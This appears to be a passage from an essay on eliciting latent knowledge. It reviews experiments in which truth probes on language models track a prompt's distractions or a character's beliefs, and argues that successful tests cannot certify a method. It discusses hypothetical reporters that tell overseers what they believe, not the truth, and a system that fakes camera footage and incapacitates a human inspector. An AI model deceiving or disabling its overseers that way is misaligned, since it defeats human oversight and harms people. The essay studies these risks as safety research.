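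A third experiment used short texts with a choice of two topics, and only implied Alice's opinion. Alice answered some examples at the start of the prompt. In the altered version, she got them right except when the text was about a company, because she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". The probes then had to classify a new text that she had not yet answered. Half of these new texts were about companies. For the company texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, and the others gave the true topic. The probes did well on the remaining texts, so they had not stopped working altogether. PCA and k-means mostly gave the true topic even for companies.

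In a fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied only the instructions, without inserting a distracting feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The unsupervised methods did better on Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and research it carefully, whether or not it attributed these instructions to a "Professor Smith". The researchers argued that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such details. But instructions might change how the model interprets a question or how much it works out about the answer, so this experiment is weaker evidence against CCS than the others.

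The results varied a good deal across models and datasets.

| Change to the prompt | Chinchilla | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Probes mostly followed the word on reviews and passage questions, but less often on topics | Similar, with lower accuracy; near chance on topics | More resistant, though some CCS probes followed the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | Followed Alice after one mention | Followed Alice after one mention | Followed Alice after repeated mentions; CCS probes split |
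| Alice's implied opinion | Almost half of CCS probes followed Alice on companies; PCA and k-means mostly did not | Mostly separated companies from other topics | Accurate with either prompt |
| Instructions on TruthfulQA | More accurate with the added instructions | Mostly at chance | Less systematic differences |

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that training to follow instructions made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust. Under the worst-case standard, this does not rescue CCS.

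### What the experiments refuted

The proofs and experiments refute the claim that a low consistency loss identifies what a model knows. They do not show that Chinchilla had no representation of the truth, or that no probe could find it. CCS was accurate on film reviews with ordinary prompts, and logistic regression, a simple probe trained with labels, worked well in all the experiments. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) used simple probes to recover right answers from models trained to give wrong ones.

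Other researchers had already doubted the explanation for CCS's success. As Farquhar and colleagues recount, Scott Emmons noticed that PCA was about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in the original results. This suggested that CCS's accuracy came mostly from the contrast pairs and very little from the consistency loss. The new experiments supported his view, since CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. Fabien Roger had constructed several different probes that all had a low CCS loss and high accuracy, so the loss did not single out one probe even among the accurate ones.

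In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS and a supervised method failed to generalise in very basic ways. CCS sometimes learned features that did not correlate with truth. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs, because consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found the truth.

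Robert Huben suggested in 2022 that language models may contain many truth-like features because they can play many roles. Burns's possible answer was that if there were only a few such features, researchers could list them all and then identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. In a summary of their work, they put the chance that CCS will not directly help with alignment above 95%, and the chance that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general will not do so at 70%.

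### Alice's opinion or two matching words

The argument about simulated beliefs assumes that the probes in the Alice experiments found something like Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in their sixth footnote that they do not know this. The probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the words match in *x*⁺ and differ in *x*⁻, so this probe outputs 1 for *x*⁺ and 0 for *x*⁻, and its answer is "positive". If she thinks the review is negative, the outputs are reversed and its answer is "negative". Its loss is zero in both cases, and it predicts her opinion perfectly without representing anything about Alice.

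The other datasets can't show whether the probe follows Alice's belief or only compares words, because their prompts also give her opinion in the same words as the label ("true" or "false", "choice 1" or "choice 2"). An experimenter could test this by having Alice say that the reviewer loved the film. A probe that compares words would then have nothing to match, but one that follows her belief should still work.

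CCS failed here under either explanation, because the probe did not follow the review. But which explanation is right affects what to expect of other methods. A stricter method might also require the probe to be consistent across paraphrases. This would rule out a probe that compares words, but not one that tracks a representation of Alice's belief, because that representation would stay the same however the prompt expressed the belief.

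Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made a general version of this point early in the twentieth century. He argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because he needs other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction is wrong, he knows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Likewise, the prediction that a CCS probe will classify reviews correctly assumes that the prompt asks about the review, that the model works out the review's sentiment despite the extra text, and that the experimenter has trained the probe properly, as well as that CCS finds knowledge.

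Burns and colleagues kept the best of ten CCS runs, while Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 seeds to see how robust the method was. Where the probes split into two groups, as they did for the implied opinion, choosing the run with the lowest loss might have selected an accurate probe. But the theorems allow both groups the same loss, so this would be luck. Choosing a run this way also would not help with Alice's stated opinion on Chinchilla, where the probes did not split.

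These results count as failures in ARC's sense only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows better. Chinchilla probably meets the first condition, because with ordinary prompts several methods separated positive from negative reviews without any labels, which would be hard to explain if the model didn't understand the difference.

The experiment with random words meets the second condition most clearly, because adding "Banana" cannot make a review more positive. The Alice experiments meet it less clearly. In the implied version, the text ends by stating that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". A probe that correctly judged whether this sentence was true would track Alice's answer, since the sentence is about what she says. The version with her stated opinion has a similar weakness, because it ends with "I think it is positive" after the prompt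 has established that everyone copies Alice.

The third condition is the hardest to establish. Logistic regression predicted the right answers from the same activations, but Farquhar and colleagues reported its accuracy on its own training data. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit its training labels well even if the activations contain little relevant information. PCA gives better evidence because it does not use labels. In their plots of the main components for the altered prompts, the activations grouped most prominently by the extra word or Alice's opinion, and less so by the review's sentiment. The model therefore still represented the sentiment, although the probe did not track it. They did not test whether Chinchilla used this representation, which the causal item on ARC's list requires.

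The experiment with random words therefore comes closest to a full counterexample, though such a dataset is unlikely in practice. Researchers would need more natural data to find out how often this kind of failure matters.

### More realistic data and more methods

CCS is now mainly of historical interest, but newer methods have had similar problems. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a study with Anthropic, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of techniques on base models from the Llama 3.1 family. Some used no labels, while others used easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training on labelled examples of an easy task in the hope that the result also works on a harder one. For instance, they trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to solutions of mathematics problems.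 They also tried bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples and these are then included in its prompt for the next round.

Canavan and colleagues' first concern was a feature that is more salient to the model than the truth. They gave a model with eight billion parameters two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect, and asked whether the first was more correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy when the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense.

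The probe is also less likely to be simply comparing words here, because the professor gives a number, which has no word in common with the "True" or "False" at the end of the text. A probe could still detect whether his number appears in the first solution, so this does not prove that it represents his belief.

Canavan and colleagues also used data with features that nobody had inserted. They asked the model whether statements from a fact-checking website were correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, although the prompt explicitly asked about accuracy. When they asked whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked the comments' toxicity at least as closely as their explicitness. These tests are more realistic than those with "Banana" and "Shed", but a model of this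 size may not know whether many political claims are true, in which case the probe missed nothing that the model knew. The mathematics test is less open to this objection, because the methods were more accurate on the same problems without the professor.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed in 2023 that CCS also performs worse when its training data are imbalanced. This could happen if someone wants to find rare malicious programs and has mostly harmless ones to train on. The normalisation in CCS works well if about half of the claims are true. If all of them are true, every text ending in "Yes" is true and every text ending in "No" is false. Subtracting the mean of each group then removes the difference in truth along with the difference in the last word.

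Suppose the model represents truth as +1 and falsehood as −1 along some direction, and a fraction *r* of the claims in the training data are true. After normalisation, the variance along this direction within each group is 4*r*(1 − *r*). This is 1 for balanced data, about 0.04 if 99% of the claims are true, and 0 if all of them are. When nearly all the claims are true, almost any other feature can therefore be more prominent than truth.

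The results only partly matched this prediction by Canavan and colleagues. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA became significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. But they did as well as with balanced data, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect, even though this should remove the difference in truth just as completely.

A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. Each method's score measured how well it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use these sequences for training. That probe scored 0.87 on the model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on the one with 8 billion. Even a good score might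 not mean that a probe recognises malicious sequences, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe could therefore have gained some accuracy by recognising that model's style.

Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with normative political claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics solutions and intermediate scores to the political claims. The researchers measured this as the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics solutions. The share is 50% if the scores for the two kinds of claim have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the political scores are all close to the average mathematics score. No method without full labels reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics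 solutions well. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct, while CCS mostly learned to distinguish mathematics from politics.

This overconfidence would be a problem for anyone who relied on the scores. But it isn't a counterexample in ARC's sense, because a normative claim has no unambiguously right answer that the reporter could get wrong. The mixture is also artificial, and the two kinds of text differed so much that a method could easily separate them by source.

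Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined many probes, since one of them might correspond to the truth even if the most prominent one did not. They took 128 or 256 random directions or principal components and weighted each by its agreement with the rest. The second used easy labelled examples to exclude irrelevant features that an unsupervised method had found on the hard task. They either added a supervised loss on the easy examples to the CCS loss or gave more weight to the components that did well on those examples.

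Both remedies helped only in some cases. Combinations of principal components were the only methods that tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning on the fact-checking data, but they did not solve the same kind of problem with news comments. No technique performed reliably on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues also tried a refinement of CCS proposed by Laurito and colleagues in 2024. It sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which should remove a prominent feature that divides the pairs into groups. It made no appreciable difference when a professor gave his opinion.

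The tests did not cover methods that change the model's weights, or models that deliberately interfere with the probe. These techniques are meant for questions without reliable labels, so Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure in actual use may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

### Probes on models that play a character

How likely a probe is to report a character's belief also depends on what happens inside a model when it plays that character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied this with probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five generic characters from the past. For each character, they collected 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They compared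 these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

On the probe's scale, the average false statement in its original data scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Prompting the model to play a character with false beliefs, or fine-tuning it on answers in that character's voice, changed what the model wrote but barely changed how the probe scored those beliefs.

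They also tried a deeper kind of character training, which trains the model on a written description of the character's worldview and then on descriptions of itself as that character. For comparison, they used models with emergent misalignment, which gave harmful answers on unrelated topics after training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice. The table gives the results for Llama. "Defends" is how often the model stands by a false claim when challenged, and "reasons from" is how often its answer to a later question relies on the claim.

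| Training | Change in probe score | Defends | Reasons from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the character's voice | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different false claims from the other rows, and its change in probe score is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible. Sturgeon and colleagues also report the figure for deeper character training as a difference between two kinds of falsehood at an earlier layer, so the probe scores are only roughly comparable.

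The first row is evidence that a probe does not have to follow the character a model is playing. Unlike the CCS probes, this probe had labels and read plain statements rather than sentences ending with the character's answer. But it did not track only truth. The character's false beliefs scored 0.43 on average after fine-tuning, which had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average for false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how coherent or likely a statement is, and many of these old beliefs sound plausible.

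Emergent misalignment is harder to interpret. When the probe gives a higher score to a falsehood, it may be reading the wrong feature, or the model may have come to represent the falsehood as true. If so, the probe would be reporting the model's knowledge correctly, and its wrong answer would not meet ARC's third condition. The model reasons from these falsehoods, which suggests some change in what it treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the result held whether or not they retrained the probe on the altered model. However, probe scores were only weakly linked to behaviour where they measured this for individual statements. In the models that played characters, the rate at which a model defended a claim rose from about 7% for low-scoring statements to 27% for high-scoring ones.

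## Why successful tests do not certify a method

Suppose a method's probes were unaffected by the words "Banana" and "Shed" and by the opinions of Alice and the professor, and could detect malicious commands however rare they were in training. The method would be a clear improvement on contrast-consistent search, but passing these tests would not certify it. Certifying a method means justifying the claim that it has no counterexample, and an experiment can only show that none turned up in the cases tested.

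1. "This method works in the worst case" is a claim about all plausible cases.
2. Any set of tests covers finitely many cases.
3. An experimenter can score answers only to checkable questions, and on those the direct translator and the human simulator may agree.
4. The predictors that people fear most may not exist yet, so nobody can test a method on them.
5. Successful tests therefore leave open whether a counterexample exists, while a single failure refutes the claim.

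Premises 1 and 2 are enough for the conclusion, unless the tests cover every case or there is an independent reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. Premises 3 and 4 are reasons to doubt the resemblance, because they suggest that the untested cases include those in which a human simulator would do the most damage.

### Popper on universal claims

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, made a general argument of this kind in the 1930s. *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) describes how scientists test a new theory. They derive predictions from it together with statements they already accept, preferring predictions that the current theory contradicts, and compare them with experimental results. A false prediction falsifies the new theory. If the predictions hold, the theory has passed for the time being, but a later result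 may still overthrow it.

Popper traces the asymmetry to the logical form of universal statements, which a report about a single case can contradict but no number of such reports can imply. The worst-case claim is that a method works in every plausible case. One failure in a plausible case contradicts this claim, while success in a thousand cases is consistent with either success or failure in the next.

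Popper also held that a statement is more informative the more possible observations it rules out. The worst-case claim rules out a plain failure in any plausible case, so it is highly informative, and a single such failure would refute it. The claim that a method usually works is much less informative because it allows some failures, so any single result is much less likely to refute it.

Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had withstood severe tests and no better theory had replaced it. He denied that corroboration makes a theory true, or even probable. Many statisticians would reject his view about probability, but the argument about ELK does not depend on it. Three thousand correct answers can be good evidence that the next answer will be correct without justifying the claim that the method works in every case.

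Popper conceded that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory either. Its defenders can always call the experiment unreliable, add an assumption to explain the result away, or change a definition. He pointed out that Newton's defenders had used such arguments against Einstein. He therefore proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists should not protect a theory from falsification in these ways.

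The word "refutes" in the conclusion therefore depends on agreement about what happened. A defender of contrast-consistent search could legitimately question the assumptions behind the experiments with Alice, because evidence can bear on them. The defender could also say that the method was only meant for prompts that don't include other people's opinions. That would save the method from refutation, but it would give up the claim that the method works in the worst case. ARC's game rules out this defense, much as Popper's rule would, because a builder who loses a round has to propose a different method.

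### Dijkstra on testing programs

Programmers know this argument from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. At a NATO conference on software engineering in Rome in October 1969, fellow computer scientist Alan Perlis suggested that some well-chosen test cases would be enough to test a program fully. Dijkstra answered, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The quotation collection *Edsger W. Dijkstra* lists this as possibly the earliest documented use of the line.

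The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception: if a function has a finite set of inputs, a programmer can prove it correct by trying them all. This is feasible for a function that has to work for every date within 10,000 years of today, since there are only about 7.3 million such dates. A predictor's inputs are also finite, but there are far too many to try. A camera with just 16 × 16 pixels, each black or white, can produce 2²⁵⁶ different frames, or about 10⁷⁷. Testing every input also requires knowing the right answer for each one, and nobody has a list of those answers for hidden thefts.

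In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope was to stop treating it as one. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) called a convincing proof the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly, in a passage Henderson quotes in *The Limits of Type Systems*. He wanted programmers to develop the proof and the program together, because proving the program correct afterwards would only add to their burden.

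This advice is hard to follow for a trained network, because gradient descent produces the parameters without producing an argument that they are correct. Researchers can study the network's computation after training, and this would weaken premise 2 if they found a mechanism that explained the reporter's answers in every case. Christiano and colleagues think this would be fairly simple if a single neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room. In the hard cases, a familiar human concept would correspond to a very complicated function of the network's internal state. There might then be many candidate interpretations, and a reporter could easily invent the structure that the researchers were looking for. To choose between interpretations, the researchers would need checks that favoured the right one, and such checks would themselves be a plausible solution to ELK.

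### Three thousand correct answers

Suppose an experimenter draws 3,000 scenes at random from the SmartVault's ordinary operation, asks a reporter about each, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

By the rule of three, if *n* tests produce no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, if the error rate were 0.1% or higher, 3,000 tests would produce at least one error at least 95% of the time.

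The bound applies only to scenes drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose hidden thefts occur in one scene in a million, and the reporter is a human simulator that answers wrongly in all of those scenes and no others. Its error rate is 0.0001%, a thousand times lower than the bound. The probability that the sample contains no hidden theft is (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰, or 99.7%. The experimenter will almost certainly see a perfect score and calculate a correct bound from it.

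A larger sample would not solve the problem, because mistaken labels favour the human simulator in a test just as they do in training. Three million scenes would include about three hidden thefts, but if a hidden theft fools the overseer, he marks the direct translator's correct answer as an error. The table assumes that every hidden theft fools the overseer and that both reporters are otherwise perfect.

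| Scenes in the test | Expected hidden thefts | Chance of no hidden theft | Errors recorded for the human simulator | Expected errors recorded for the direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0 | 0.003 |
| 3 million | 3 | 5% | 0 | 3 |
| 30 million | 30 | almost zero | 0 | 30 |

More data of this kind makes the wrong reporter, the human simulator, look better. Even in the small sample, a single hidden theft would raise the 95% upper bound on the direct translator's error rate from 0.10% to 0.16%, while the human simulator would keep its perfect score.

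ARC's proposals for tolerating bad labels only partly help. One is to penalise an answer only if a person confidently judges it worse than some alternative. This avoids penalising a reporter for disagreeing with the overseer about scenes he is unsure of, but the overseer in the example is sure. An AI critic might make him doubt his judgement. If he then withholds it, the direct translator is no longer wrongly penalised, but the human simulator isn't penalised either, because the scene no longer counts.

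Using the reporter can also change how often hidden thefts occur, because the SmartVault's search favours plans with good footage. In *My research methodology*, Christiano notes that faked footage can look much better than any real future the system could bring about. Suppose one plan in a million involves a hidden theft, the search compares a million random plans, and faked footage always looks best. The probability that at least one of those plans involves a hidden theft is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the reporter misses these thefts, about 63% of the plans the vault carries out will involve one, compared with one in a million of the plans it searches.

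The calculation so far covers one reporter, but the claim is about the method that produced it. Asking one reporter three thousand questions tests the method on only one predictor and one training run. Another run on the same data may produce a different reporter, as happened with the CCS probes that differed in whether they tracked Alice's implied opinion. If a method works on ten different predictors, the same formula with *n* = 10 gives an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate. Getting the bound below 5% takes successes on about 60 predictors. These bounds hold only if the predictors are a random sample of those on which people will use the method, and nobody can sample the predictors that developers will train ten years from now.

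### Tests that look for failures

Instead of sampling at random, an experimenter can hire people to attack the method, or have another model search for inputs on which the reporter gives wrong answers. This objection weakens premise 2, because the strength of the evidence then depends on how likely the tests were to find a failure rather than on how many cases they cover.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this idea. In her view, data support a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning a test that would very probably have exposed a flaw if the claim had one. The random sample of 3,000 scenes was not a severe test of the claim that the reporter detects hidden thefts, since it had only a 0.3% chance of containing a hidden theft. Suppose the experimenter instead stages 3,000 hidden thefts, knows what happened in each, and finds no errors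 in the reporter's answers. The rule of three then bounds the error rate on hidden thefts of this kind at 0.1%, a far stronger result from the same number of questions.

Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that, given more time, they would try to defeat particular proposals by training reporters on weaker data and testing them against overseers who had no part in the training.

However, a test is severe only relative to a particular flaw. Somebody had to think of each staged theft and know how to carry it out, so the thefts will not include an attack that relies on a transistor effect no human understands, except by accident. An automated search could find such an attack, but the experimenter would then have to recognise that the reporter's answer was wrong. A team that would find 99% of the failures people can recognise, and none of the others, has severely tested the method for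 recognisable failures but has hardly tested whether it always works.

### Hiding the truth from an overseer

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks because the experimenter can check some answers that the overseer can't. The experimenter can simulate an overseer who sees less, train the reporter on that overseer's labels, and score it on questions only the experimenter can answer. The two reporters then disagree on questions with known answers, so a test can tell them apart. Several experiments have used this design, which is the best reply to the complaint that nobody can ever observe the difference between the reporters.

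The experimenter's knowledge still limits what a test can show. A reporter may pass by answering as a well-informed person would, but it will then fail where nobody is well informed. This is also why ARC rejected the proposal to have the vault's operator supply the labels. Christiano and colleagues add that if a human operator ever carried out a plan that exploited unknown physics, he would probably have found it by chance and would be just as surprised by the result as the observer. A reporter that predicts the operator's answers would therefore be wrong, even though the operator chose the plan.

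Other questions become checkable later. A laboratory can determine a protein's structure after a model has predicted it, and the vault's owner can send somebody to look at the pedestal. An experimenter who waits can score a reporter on questions that nobody could answer when it responded. This makes many more tests possible, but it relies on the later check being harder to corrupt than the camera. ARC treats a human inspector as another sensor. In the worst case ARC considers, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes his report itself.

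People may also be able to catch a bad reporter without knowing the right answer to any particular question. Suppose two scenes are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only in the first, and someone comparing the answers may notice that the difference makes no sense. Christiano and colleagues considered using checks like this during training. If a reporter has no information about which other scenes its answer will be compared with, its answers have to be consistent across an enormous number of combinations. They mention a parallel in complexity theory, where a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two provers that cannot communicate than by questioning only one.

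A reporter trained to pass consistency checks may learn to give whatever answers look consistent to a person. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to pass these checks while giving false answers, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They call their argument far from watertight. There might be a check that makes honest answers much easier to compute than consistent false ones, which would be useful even though the check could not certify the method.

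### Whether models are still too weak to test

In 2021, ARC worked on paper rather than through experiments, partly because existing models were too weak to exhibit some of the problems it cared about. As of 2026, that reason is out of date in at least one respect. Models can now understand a question about whether a diamond is still in a room, and Gekhman and colleagues found signs that even models with seven to nine billion parameters have information that their output does not express. Researchers can therefore run meaningful tests of elicitation on present-day models.

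ARC's hardest cases require a predictor that relies on facts no person or assistant could establish with reasonable effort. Models have become much stronger since 2021, so it would be rash to claim that none of them has such knowledge. But the experiments on probes described earlier mostly used open models with seven to 70 billion parameters, which were not the strongest available. And if a model does have knowledge that nobody else can obtain, nobody can use it for a test question with a known answer. Stronger models therefore weaken premise 4, the claim that the relevant predictors do not exist, but make premise 3 more of a problem.

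A success on today's models would carry over to stronger ones if the method worked for a reason that does not depend on scale. ARC's report gives an example in which the reason would depend on scale, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in a large area, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, and a human simulator has to store people's rules for how objects behave.

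The method under test penalises complexity, so training favours the simpler of two reporters that fit the labels equally well. The direct translator's complexity is proportional to the number of cells in an object, while the human simulator's grows more slowly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the translator needs one unit of description per cell and the human simulator always needs 1,000 units. The method then yields the direct translator for objects of 5, 50 or 500 cells and the human simulator for objects of 2,000 cells. An experimenter who tested only the three smaller sizes would see the method succeed every time, with no decline in accuracy from which to predict the failure at 2,000 cells.

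Christiano and colleagues claim only that such a crossing is possible, and they think a real predictor's messiness could delay it. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works for a Bayes net with fewer than a billion parameters and for a realistic model with fewer than a trillion, because most of the realistic model's parameters do not belong to a single model of the world. If so, developers could rely on the method through several generations of models before it failed.

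Some successes carry over to later models much more easily. *My research methodology* gives the example of showing that a model can perform some task "easily enough", such as modeling certain human preferences. If the models of 2021 could do it, later ones probably can too. One success is enough here because the claim is only that a model can do the task, whereas certifying a method requires showing that it will never fail.

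### Proofs and their assumptions

Someone might grant all four premises but object to the conclusion because nothing else certifies a method either. A proof holds only if its assumptions do, and a program with a correctness proof can still fail because the hardware is faulty or because the proof was about the wrong property. Dijkstra's notes include a chapter on the validity of proofs versus the validity of implementations. If proofs also leave counterexamples possible, tests may not be special in failing to certify a method.

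Christiano would agree with much of it. In *My research methodology* he compares his work with theoretical computer science, where the worst case for an algorithm may be a particular graph on which it runs slowly. Nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a theorist can specify that graph. If a failure story violates an assumption that seems necessary for alignment to be possible at all, Christiano may also adopt the assumption and discard the story. For ELK, there is also no formal definition of what a model knows, so it isn't yet clear what a proof would have to establish.

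A proof at least limits where the remaining counterexamples can be. Suppose somebody proved that a method yields a direct translator for every predictor that works by inference in a Bayes net. Anyone looking for a failure would know to examine other kinds of predictor, the code, and the proof's definition of a correct translation. After 3,000 successful tests, the remaining counterexamples could be anywhere outside the sample. The error bound is also a theorem, and it assumes that the scenes are a random sample of those that matter and that the labels are right. Hidden thefts put both assumptions in doubt.

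### Good odds instead of certainty

The most practically important objection is to premise 1. It holds that nobody who deploys a system needs a method that works in all plausible cases. Aircraft, medicines and bridges do not meet that standard, and people use them because they will probably work. The argument would then be valid but irrelevant to developers.

Readers argued about this in the comments on *My research methodology*. One pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet someone who kept betting that new bridges would stay up once completed could consistently win money. Another replied that such bets only win because engineers know how to design a bridge that stands up, and that nobody could do the equivalent for alignment. A third asked whether bridges hadn't fallen down quite often for thousands of years, until builders had seen enough failures and developed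 exact models.

Christiano said that if someone asked him for a bridge that stands even in the worst case, he would first wonder why that should be possible. He preferred a comparison with software. If unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, he considers that a failure properly written code should robustly avoid.

The two comparisons differ in where the dangerous inputs come from. An engineer can learn from past loads what to expect on a bridge, because traffic and wind are not aimed at its weakest point. Past malicious files are a poor guide to the next one, since its author is searching for a weakness in the software. The SmartVault is more like the software, because it searches through plans until it finds one with excellent footage. If a developer used a reporter only to answer questions about a fixed stream of ordinary scenes,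 with no search and no attacker, the comparison with bridges would be fair and the 0.1% bound might be enough.

There are also standards between good odds and certainty. One reader of Christiano's essay distinguished five.

| Standard | Satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive | Somebody can tell a story about how the method works |
| Typical case | People have tried hard to think of failures, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome |
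| Worst case | People have tried hard and cannot think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | People have tried hard and cannot think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | They can also argue from concrete and very likely premises that the method will not fail |

Christiano replied that he sees little difference between the worst-case standard and ordinary paranoia, because how plausible a failure must be is a matter of degree. He regards the last standard as a much more distant goal, and expects experiments to increasingly replace theory on the way to it. Successful tests help most with the typical-case standard, which is about what is likely. They can also count towards the worst-case standard if their designers tried hard to produce a failure.

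Developers may have to settle for a method that will probably work. Christiano saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters. For that situation, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters by different methods and distrusting an observation if any reporter flags it as mistaken. They think this precaution is important because it is so unclear how to extrapolate from experiments. Without this precaution, they would probably advise a much more conservative approach.

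Using several reporters helps less if they tend to miss the same thefts. If ten reporters each miss half of all hidden thefts independently, all ten will miss about one theft in a thousand. If all ten are human simulators, they will miss every theft that would fool a person, and their agreement will look like confirmation that nothing was stolen.

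## What the successful experiments establish

Experimenters can tell whether a reporter's answers match the truth or only the beliefs of the people who labelled its training data, provided the experimenters know some answers that the labellers don't. They can plant a false persona or a secret in the model, restrict what the overseer knows, or use measurements that sometimes disagree with the real outcome. They can also record the reporter's answers and wait until someone can check them. Several methods have done well in such tests.

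### A model that gives wrong answers for Bob

Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned language models, which they called "quirky", to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. They prepared 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, and gave each question both a correct label and a label that followed Bob's rule. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one. For 24 + 31, Alice accepts 55 and Bob accepts 65. In another dataset, Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero. The researchers wanted somewhat plausible errors, so they did not just reverse the correct labels or add random noise.

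They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which produced 96 quirky models. They then trained linear probes on the activations of a single layer to predict whether an answer was right.

In the most demanding test, the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and scored them only on Bob's hard ones. Easy questions were the easiest quarter of a dataset, and hard questions were the hardest quarter. For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. For questions about cities, it depended on population, because models tend to know less about obscure places.

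The labels alone do not determine what such a probe learns. On Alice's questions, the right answer is also the answer the model has learned to give, so a probe that reads the truth and a probe that reads what the model is about to output fit the training data equally well. Their answers differ only when Bob's name appears. The direct translator and the human simulator also fit their training data equally well, but the human simulator copies a person's belief instead of the model's output.

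### How much of the gap the probes recovered

Mallen and Belrose scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour the probe had recovered:

recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

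The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the correct labels, of a probe trained on Bob's labels with Bob in the prompt. On hard questions, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best method reached 0.79. From these rounded figures, the best method recovered 0.26/0.34, or about 76%, of the gap between floor and ceiling. Mallen and Belrose report 75%.

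The table shows the share recovered by four of their methods, averaged over models and datasets. The last column applies only to the methods that work without labels, which can also train on hard questions and on Bob's.

| Probe | Alice's questions to Bob's | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | – |
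| Logistic regression on single prompts | 81% | 68% | – |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Principal component of contrast pairs | 66% | 54% | 36% |

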